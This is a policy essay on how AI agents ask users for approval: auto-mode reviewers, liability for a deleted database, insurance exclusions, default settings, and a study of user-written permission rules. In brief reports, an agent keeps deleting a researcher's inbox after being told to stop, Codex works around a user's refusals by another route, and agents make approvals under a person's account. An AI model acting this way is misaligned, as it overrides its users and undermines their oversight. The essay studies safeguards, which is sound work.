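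*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that adopted auto mode. One of them, the healthcare technology company Garner Health, made it the default for all 550 employees, including those who don't write software. Its platform engineers used managed settings to replace their hand-maintained lists of approved commands with one policy.

Garner's agents research a task, write down what they have learned, challenge their own assumptions and then build the result. They pause for a person only when they need context they can't find themselves. The company removed most permission prompts but kept these requests for missing information, which is a desirable combination if users object to permission prompts but not to questions like these.

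Gusto adopted auto mode to stop engineers from bypassing checks. In about 10% of the sessions that the team analyzed after mid-May, the reviewer refused at least one action, though this figure does not show how many of the refusals were right. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, still approves each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and weighs the time saved against "how catastrophic" a mistake would be.

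Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had refused to let engineers skip permission prompts because its security and legal staff considered it too dangerous. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started building a reviewer in which a small model would approve the routine 90% of actions and send the rest to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its own reviewer, auto mode. Auto mode asks people less often than Zhou's design would have, because it usually has the agent look for another route first.

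These are a vendor's accounts of satisfied customers, so a company that tried auto mode and turned it off wouldn't be among them. They are more useful for showing which approvals customers kept. Two customers wanted to be asked before the agent dealt with other people. Zhou switches auto mode off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and reads each comment before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages Garner's platform engineers, configured the reviewer not to approve Slack messages or emails.

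If the market selected most strongly against questions that protect outsiders, this kind of question would probably disappear early. It may survive because a colleague who gets a strange message will complain to the person whose name is on it. But the shop's customers may never learn that an agent exposed their addresses, so the programmer has less reason to ask for a prompt that would protect them.

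OpenAI also restricts its own employees' use of Codex. Its policy, described in May (OpenAI, 2026), requires Codex to run in a sandbox, blocks some websites and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Employees can't override these requirements. OpenAI uses Auto-review for requests to leave the sandbox, so a model does much of the approving. The company also logs approval decisions, and an AI system examines them when a security alert involves Codex.

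Administrators do seem to limit the use of bypass mode. They can ban it, and a company that runs thousands of sessions will see failures that an individual user wouldn't. But the companies in these examples mostly replaced people's approvals with an automated reviewer and did little to increase how often agents ask questions. An administrator who counts only the company's losses will still undervalue prompts that protect its customers.

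### Who pays for a deleted database

Liability could make the company take those losses into account. Suppose the shop's agent deletes the order database. The shop spends $2,000 on repairs, and 80 customers each lose a $100 order, for a total loss of $10,000.

The shop may first try to recover its money from the vendor. Software contracts commonly limit a vendor's liability to what the customer paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as missed sales. If the shop pays $100 a month under such a contract, it can recover at most $1,200. It would still have to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is difficult if the contract makes the customer responsible for checking the agent's work. A large company may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but the shop probably can't.

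The customers have a better claim against the shop. They paid it for their orders, so it normally has to deliver them or refund the money, whatever happened to its records. The shop can't avoid this by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travelers. A Canadian tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. A chatbot that answers questions is a simpler case than an agent that changes a database, but the same reasoning should apply.

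California has put a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. So the shop could still blame the vendor for an agent that deletes databases without asking, and the vendor could respond that the shop had turned prompts off.

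Many customers won't pursue $100 even when they have a clear right to compensation. If all 80 customers claim, the shop loses the full $10,000, and a prompt before the command is worth $1.36 to it even with the inattentive programmer. If only one in five claims, the shop loses $3,600 and the prompt is worth $0.49. Answering the prompt costs $0.50, so the shop is again slightly better off without it.

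The customers would find it harder to sue the vendor, because they have no contract with it and American negligence law generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses caused by a stranger. Other laws can sometimes allow a claim. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against a maker of hiring software, because employers had allegedly delegated the screening of applicants to it. That early ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

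### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive lets some people claim against a vendor they have no contract with. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A contract can't remove this liability to the injured person.

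This could matter when an agent fails to ask a question. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court could decide that they are entitled to expect an agent to confirm before erasing their files. A warning in the manual wouldn't protect the vendor, because under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if they refuse. Since an agent's logs may be the only record of what it did, this makes keeping them secret less advantageous.

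The directive covers much less than this might suggest. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- **Death or injury**, including medically recognized psychological harm.
- **Damage to property**, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work.
- **Lost or corrupted data**, unless the owner uses it for professional purposes.

If an agent deletes family photographs from someone's own laptop, the owner may have a claim. The shop has no claim for its order database because it uses the data for business. Its customers probably have no claim either, because they lost money on orders rather than data of their own. A leak of their addresses wouldn't by itself give them a claim, since the directive doesn't count a breach of privacy as damage. They would have to rely on privacy law or their contract with the shop.

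The directive therefore gives vendors a stronger reason to prevent agents from destroying consumers' files than to prevent the losses most common in business use. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

### Prompts that protect the vendor

Negligence law can use a test close to the formula for when a prompt is worth its cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Someone who omits a precaution that costs less than the expected loss is negligent. The shop's command had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of harm, an expected loss of $10, so a $0.50 prompt looks like an obvious precaution.

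Hand's comparison leaves out the chance that the programmer would catch the mistake. The customers would normally have to show that the prompt would probably have prevented their loss. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so the shop could argue, perhaps correctly, that its programmer would have clicked "allow" anyway.

A prompt can also help a vendor in court without protecting anyone. If the programmer approved the deletion, the vendor can argue that the decision was the programmer's. Kunsman, the engineer at Gusto, accepts this view of the user's role: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Fear of lawsuits could lead vendors to add prompts before every slightly risky command, which would tire users and make them less likely to notice the dangerous commands.

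An automated reviewer makes it harder for a vendor to shift the blame to the user, because the vendor's own product approved the action. Anthropic and OpenAI have still moved toward asking users less often, which suggests that liability hasn't yet been a strong reason to make agents stop and ask. The companies may believe that their reviewers reduce harm enough to justify the risk, or that limits in their contracts protect them.

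Legal pressure would be more useful if courts looked at whether a safeguard worked, and treated a good undo system or an isolated database as an alternative to asking the user for confirmation. A vendor could then reduce its liability by making the agent safer in whatever way cost least. It would have a reason to add questions mainly where nothing else prevents the harm, such as before the agent acts on an ambiguous instruction.

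### Exclusions and gaps in coverage

If a company has insurance, the insurer may pay instead. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered some AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the early years of hacking, when insurers found that they were covering data breaches they had never priced. They then excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

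In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG4047, removes general liability coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" a system that can create content, including code. Lyons expects disputes about how much this excludes. If an agent wrote faulty code for a heater, an engineer reviewed and approved it, and the heater caused a fire, the insurer could argue that the fire arose out of AI, while the company could argue that it arose out of the engineer's mistake. If the insurer won, the company would lose coverage for the fire even if the engineer had reviewed the code carefully.

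General liability policies don't usually treat data as property, so the shop would more likely claim for its database under a cyber policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that this claim may fail too, because most cyber policies cover losses from a particular security event, such as a break-in or an employee stealing data. If an agent deletes the database using a password the shop gave it, no hacker was involved, and there may have been no unauthorized access.

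Insurers disagree about whether cyber insurance covers losses caused by AI agents. QBE treats AI as increasing existing cyber risks, and continues to cover ordinary cyber incidents caused by AI. Other insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. This would exclude many of the losses that a clarifying question could prevent. For example, when an agent misreads "clean up old branches" and deletes colleagues' work, there has been no attack or software failure.

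How coverage of AI is changing depends on the type of insurance. In August, Claims Journal reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policy wording still didn't address AI, which could lead to disputed claims. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most businesses hadn't checked whether theirs had changed, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

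An exclusion can improve safety. If the shop knows it will have to pay for the agent's mistakes itself, it has more reason to limit what the agent can do or to require approval. A policy that silently covers those mistakes at the same price for every customer weakens that reason. But this only works if the company knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, interviewed by Hinton (2026) for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, says many companies have lost coverage for AI without buying anything to replace it. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, so it benefits if they worry about this gap, but Lucas reports much the same problem.

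If the shop has no insurance and not enough money to pay, the customers bear the loss. The threat of a $1 million judgment also has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt at $50,000.

### Whether insurers reward asking

Several insurers now sell coverage specifically for AI. Claims Journal names Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re's AiSure, which cover problems such as a model performing worse than promised or producing false information. An insurer that covers agents' mistakes could charge lower premiums to companies whose agents ask their users questions at the right times. Those companies would then see part of a good question's value in their premiums, which is otherwise hard to see because the harm it prevented never happened.

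The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) provides the clearest public evidence of what such an insurer wants. It launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance with audits and a safety standard for agents, AIUC-1 (Fortune, 2025). One founder had been an early employee of Anthropic and another had been chief operating officer of METR. Outside auditors check a company's controls, while AIUC runs technical tests and decides whether to issue a certificate.

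AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the text of the standard. Under the standard, companies should prevent an agent from using its tools in unauthorized ways by restricting it to approved tools, limiting how many actions it can take or how much money it can handle, and logging what it does. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional. An outside tester must also try to make the agent misuse its tools at least every three months.

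AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The company limits which payment tool the agent can use and the size of each transaction, and a tester then tries to get around those limits. Requiring a person to approve refunds is optional. Other parts of the standard call for a way to flag high-risk outputs and for users to be able to stop an agent. The rules on tool use don't mention clarifying questions.

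Human approval might still lower a company's premium, since an insurer can ask about more than the standard requires. But insurers don't seem to have published discounts for it, and AIUC made it optional, which suggests that insurers may value other controls more.

Suppose the shop's agent runs 1,000 risky commands a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing customers $8,000, and an insurer covers those customers' losses. The insurer expects to pay $8,000 a year. If the inattentive programmer answers a prompt before each command, the expected payout falls by $1,088. The prompts cost the shop $500 in time but save it $272 in repairs, a net cost of $228, so the shop would accept them for any premium discount above that amount. A discount of $600, for example, would benefit both the shop and the insurer.

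An automated reviewer that catches 89% of harmful commands would save the insurer $7,120. Adding prompts would save about $46 more, because only six of the 1,053 cases in Anthropic's experiment involved a tester refusing a command that auto mode allowed. That saving is far less than the value of the time the shop would spend answering prompts. A well-informed insurer would therefore offer a discount for the reviewer but not for the prompts.

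The calculation could differ for clarifying questions, because a reviewer often can't tell what the user meant by an ambiguous instruction. An insurer that covered misunderstandings would have a good reason to favor agents that ask when an instruction is unclear. It would first need to know how often each agent asks and how much harm the questions prevent.

Insurance startups are also building checks that don't need a person. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco company that has raised $10 million, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. A company that pays for failures has a strong incentive to build a good reviewer. This could avoid the conflict described earlier, in which vendors make their reviewers too lenient because users dislike false alarms. But the insurer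 also has a reason to block too much, because it pays for the harm while the customer suffers the delays.

### Thin data and paper approvals

Insurers set prices by comparing past losses, and they have few losses from AI to compare. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies whose agents ask good questions and 100 whose agents don't, and expects one claim a year from the first group and two from the second. The second group is twice as risky, but there is about a 39% chance that it will make no more claims than the first in a given year. To detect the difference reliably, the insurer would need many more customers or several years of records, and the agents will have changed by then.

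If a vendor releases a model that misreads a common instruction, thousands of companies could suffer the same loss in the same week. According to Claims Journal, some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organizations. The vendor's decisions matter most for these failures, since an individual company can't change how the model was trained. Insurers that exclude such failures will have less reason to put pressure on the vendor.

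AIUC has proposed that financial companies record near misses as well as losses, along with whichever control prevented the harm. This would help with the central difficulty in premise 2, that an averted loss usually leaves no trace. If an agent asked which branches to delete and the user's answer stopped it from deleting colleagues' work, the record would show that the question had been valuable. But companies would have to agree on what counts as a near miss, and they might not want to give their insurer a list of their near misses.

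AIUC also has a financial interest in its own standard. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC doesn't carry the full risk of the policies. It earns commission on a partner insurer's business, including a *contingent* commission, which usually depends on how profitable the policies are. It could therefore lose income if certified agents fail, but it has less at stake than an insurer that pays every claim. Critics quoted by Mindgard, which sells AI security services, object that one company writes the standard, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence.

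Auditors may also encourage companies to collect approvals without real review. A company that needs to show "human oversight" can turn on permission prompts and give the auditor a log showing that a person approved every command. The log would look the same whether or not the person read the commands. At Bashi AI, agents made some of the approvals that GitHub recorded under Manji's account. A requirement for human approval could therefore keep prompts in the product long after they stopped protecting anyone.

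AIUC's submission recommends testing whether a control works in practice as well as whether it exists. An auditor could test human approval by mixing a few harmless imitations of dangerous commands into an employee's ordinary approval prompts, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the employee approved most of the imitations, the company would have to make the prompts rarer and clearer, or stop counting them as a safeguard.

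## Default settings and better ways to ask

Individual users have no administrator to lock an agent's settings and no insurer to reward careful settings. For most of them, the vendor's default (the setting that applies when they choose nothing) probably determines how often the agent asks.

### How firmly people stick to defaults

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of the employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, although both groups had the same options. Most of the new participants also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, and some would probably have saved more if they had chosen for themselves.

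In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that if half of people would otherwise choose an option, about three-quarters choose it when it's the default. The effect varied a lot between studies.

Permission prompts seem to be a weak default. Claude Code used to require approval for each action unless the user chose otherwise, yet a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode. An employee who ignores a pension form can forget about it, but a user who keeps the prompts has to answer them all day. Frequent prompts give people a reason to switch, sometimes to a setting with no checks at all. The automated reviewer that replaced the prompts as the default in August will probably keep more of its users because it rarely interrupts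 them.

### What happened to earlier warnings

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to the public in 2007, introduced User Account Control, a feature that stopped to ask for the user's approval whenever a program tried to make a change that needed administrator rights. In a 2008 post on its *Engineering Windows 7* blog, Microsoft reported that users approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. In one lab study, only 13% of participants could explain in any detail why the prompt appeared.

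The prompts did lead developers to rewrite programs that required administrator rights unnecessarily, because those programs now annoyed customers. Within a year, the number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149, and the share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. But users approved the remaining prompts about as readily as before.

Browser warnings had more varied results. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* compares approval fatigue to these warnings and claims that users click through over 90% of insecure-connection warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded more than 25 million warnings in the field and found lower rates. People continued past 70% of insecure-connection warnings in Chrome and 33% in Firefox, and past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings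 in either browser. Insecure-connection warnings often come from a harmless fault in a website's setup, while malware warnings are usually right, so people may have been responding sensibly to how reliable each kind was.

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, redesigned Chrome's insecure-connection warning. They made the button for leaving the page prominent and hid the option to continue behind a link. The share of people who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but the researchers failed in their other aim of making people understand the warning.

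This design worked because turning back was usually the safer choice and had few drawbacks. "Refuse" is usually the wrong answer to an agent's permission prompt, so making it more prominent everywhere would mostly hold up harmless work. A more prominent "Refuse" would suit the few actions that an automated reviewer has already flagged as doubtful.

### Two definitions of a safe default

An autonomy setting determines what an agent may do without a person's approval. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, rather than treating it as a consequence of its capability. Developers therefore need a way to decide which setting is safe enough to be the default.

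In March 2026, Anthropic called requiring approval for every file edit and command "a safe default". This is the *asks-most* definition, under which the safest setting gives the user the most chances to refuse. By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. That comparison implies a *least-harm* definition, under which the safest default leads to the least expected harm given how people actually behave, including switching the default off.

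Suppose a vendor's agents attempt 100 clearly dangerous commands. If the default is to ask every time, and a quarter of the commands occur in bypass mode, users see 75 of them. If they catch 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop about 10. If the default is an automated reviewer that catches 89%, and only 10% of the commands occur in bypass mode, the reviewer sees 90 and stops about 80. Even if users caught every dangerous command they saw, asking every time would stop only 75.

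The 10% is a guess, and some bypass sessions run on disposable machines where a dangerous command does little damage. Even so, the gap is large enough that the reviewer would almost certainly do better on clearly dangerous commands. It might not do better on ambiguous instructions, where auto mode's reviewer did no better than chance in one test. A default could combine the reviewer with an agent that readily asks what the user meant.

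One practical advantage of the asks-most definition is that anyone can check whether a product asks. Estimating expected harm requires data that mostly only the vendor has, and the vendor decides whose losses to count. The estimate can also change between versions. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A later change could weaken the reviewer, and users would not see that change either.

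### Rules that users write in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they might do better by deciding what to allow before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including handling email and arranging an airport trip. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

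Yan divided the participants into three groups:

- **Approve everything (34 people).** They allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Model first (44 people).** A model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- **Own rules (35 people).** They first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

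| Result | Approve everything | Model first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group. People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their group. Every action involving private information was an overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any required action, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know which actions would come up, so not ruling them out in advance may have seemed reasonable.

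Yan can't explain why this group approved so much more when asked. Perhaps the strictest people had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompts. But even with those automatic blocks counted as refusals, 60% of overreaching actions ran, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already been careful. The groups didn't reliably differ in how much control they felt they had.

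The day was simulated, so nobody risked their own money or data. Yan recruited some people for the rules group after the other groups were complete, but the result was similar without them. The difference between the rules group and the model-first group was no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Approving an overreach also isn't always a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad that it offered.

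In this experiment, the setting that asked most often gave the best protection, unlike in the calculation for coding agents. A likely reason is that eighteen plain-language prompts are fewer than the 25 that the reviewer in Turan's model can handle before tiring, while a coding agent can produce hundreds. Asking often by default may therefore suit an assistant that takes a few consequential actions a day.

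The model-first group saw only the actions that a model flagged as doubtful, a setup that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reported testing. These participants saw every overreach and far fewer harmless prompts, yet they blocked no more overreaches than people who saw every action. Filtering alone may not make people more careful. However, the prompts didn't show that a model had flagged the action, and prompts that did might have worked better.

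A "never" rule also depends on software that recognizes what each tool does. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in a forbidden category.

### Improving the question

Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt show whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when they can't. The best evidence for showing effects comes from Caper, which runs a command in isolation and shows a reviewer what changed. It greatly reduced hidden damage in tests, but the reviewer was an AI model. People still approved many of the overreaches even though Yan's prompts already named the data, the recipient or the amount. Clearer prompts probably help most when users can't see a command's effects from its text, as with a setup script.

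Agents could also give users clearer ways to refuse. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish between "don't read my passwords file" and "don't attempt anything that needs my password".

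An agent can ask a question without stopping work. OpenAI's Astra model can continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. For actions the user can reverse, Yan proposes a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the user cancels it. In the overnight example, a 30-second countdown would replace an eight-hour wait. But a sleeping user can't cancel the action, so a countdown would be a bad choice for deleting a database.

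Grouping questions means people have to get back into other work less often. If each answer takes 20 seconds and getting back into other work takes another five minutes, five separate questions take almost 27 minutes, while five asked together take less than seven. Anthropic presents Claude Code's plan mode as a way of grouping approvals, and says users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. Users often reject plans, which supports this. But users can miss one dangerous item in a group of harmless ones, and in HiL-Bench most of the missing information became apparent only after work had begun. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end, so a few grouped checkpoints may work better than one.

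*Reframing LLM Agent Security* reviewed 21 agent systems and found that clicking "always allow" keeps widening what an agent can do, with no systematic way to narrow it again. Making these saved permissions expire would fix this. Android already withdraws some permissions from apps that people haven't opened for months. For agents, expiry after disuse seems better than expiry on a fixed date, which would bring back prompts for the commands people use most. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm either kind of expiry would prevent.

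Yan also suggests that a product could notice repeated approvals and offer a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person. But repeated approvals may only reflect fatigue, and asking users to confirm the rule helps only if they read it. Similar suggestions in Claude Code have led people to accept rules that allow any Python program, so keeping the proposed rule narrow matters more than having the user confirm it.

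Vendors can also make bypass mode harder to turn on. In Claude Code's terminal version, Anthropic named the option "dangerously-skip-permissions". Many people used it anyway, though more might have done so under a friendlier name. It might be more useful for the tool to check, when someone turns on bypass mode, whether the agent is running in a disposable environment and offer to create one if it isn't. This would protect people who are tired of prompts without making them put up with more.

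### What personal agents ask before they spend or send

Yan's scripted assistant resembles products that people can already use. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that look for ways to help while their users do other things. Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that this background research uses tools that can only read the user's connected apps. In one example from OpenAI, a Dot noticed that a tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, and starts a refund request "once you approve".

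*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Wallet feature similarly completes purchases with the user's approval. Dots can now also sign in to websites with stored passwords, which could let them reach a shop's checkout without Wallet. The user's protection against unapproved purchases would then depend on whether the same approval applies there.

Other vendors require approval for different actions. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* says that its Work agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside service. This rule covers many edits a user could easily reverse, so it probably produces more prompts. Anthropic has let users of its Claude apps choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each action, so a user could let Claude read a calendar freely but not send an invitation. But in October it announced that its automated reviewer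 would become the default in most of those apps.

OpenAI includes the approval step in its advertising examples, which suggests that the company expects the step to reassure consumers. This is some evidence against premise 3, that products which ask less sell better. But sending an invoice or buying something affects the user's money and reputation, so one would expect these approvals to survive even if the market selected against others.

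Users and companies can also change these settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that people can set account-wide defaults before they connect a particular app, so they may have to decide without knowing what the agent will try to do there. Yan's participants had the same difficulty. For agents that companies build for their staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change something need human approval by default, but that the agent's author can change this. The person who decides whether the agent needs approval may therefore not be the person whose email it sends.

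Default settings may affect many people. OpenAI now offers Dots worldwide on its Plus, Pro and Business plans and turns them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise.

Telling an agent to ask before acting is also much weaker than using a product that won't send or delete anything without the user's approval. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued after being told to stop.

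### Whether the law should require a minimum

Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to require specific interaction patterns, and that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, agrees and argues that existing rules wrongly assume a person is involved in every decision.

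Anthropic sells long unattended runs, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its standard would also be quite demanding if a regulator applied it literally. A sleeping user can't intervene, so an overnight run would fail it unless some other check took the user's place.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is closer to Anthropic's position than one might expect. It requires developers to design each high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The law doesn't require people to approve every action, but for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people can get credit. The shop's coding agent normally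 wouldn't count as high-risk.

A law could also require models to put human control ahead of finishing the task, and to fail a task rather than work around a restriction. In Anthropic's tests, such a model would have given up when it reached the state agency's fee instead of asking the user, who might have been willing to pay.

The best argument for a legal minimum is that skipped prompts can harm outsiders. The shop's inattentive programmer gains by skipping a prompt that would be worth $1.36 to everyone affected, and a vendor that insists on the prompt may lose the programmer to a rival. If every vendor had to ask, none would lose customers for asking. The rule could cover only irreversible actions, which appeared to make up just 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's sample. That would mean eight prompts per 1,000 actions, or less than three minutes of reading. But the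 0.8% is an average based on Claude's classifications, and an agent that only emails customers would need approval for most of its important actions.

The best argument against the law is that it would preserve a check that often fails. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands and caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer missed. A company could comply by logging clicks, much as a driver could satisfy a steering sensor with a weight on the wheel. Vendors that had to build prompts would also have less reason to invest in undo systems or better reviewers.

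A legal minimum based on results would avoid much of this. The law could require vendors to show that their products stop a certain share of planted dangerous actions, whether a person or software stops them. Such a test would work less well for misunderstandings, since only the user knows what they meant. For those, the law could require that an agent be able to reach its user before taking an irreversible action, and forbid the product from answering the agent's question on the user's behalf.
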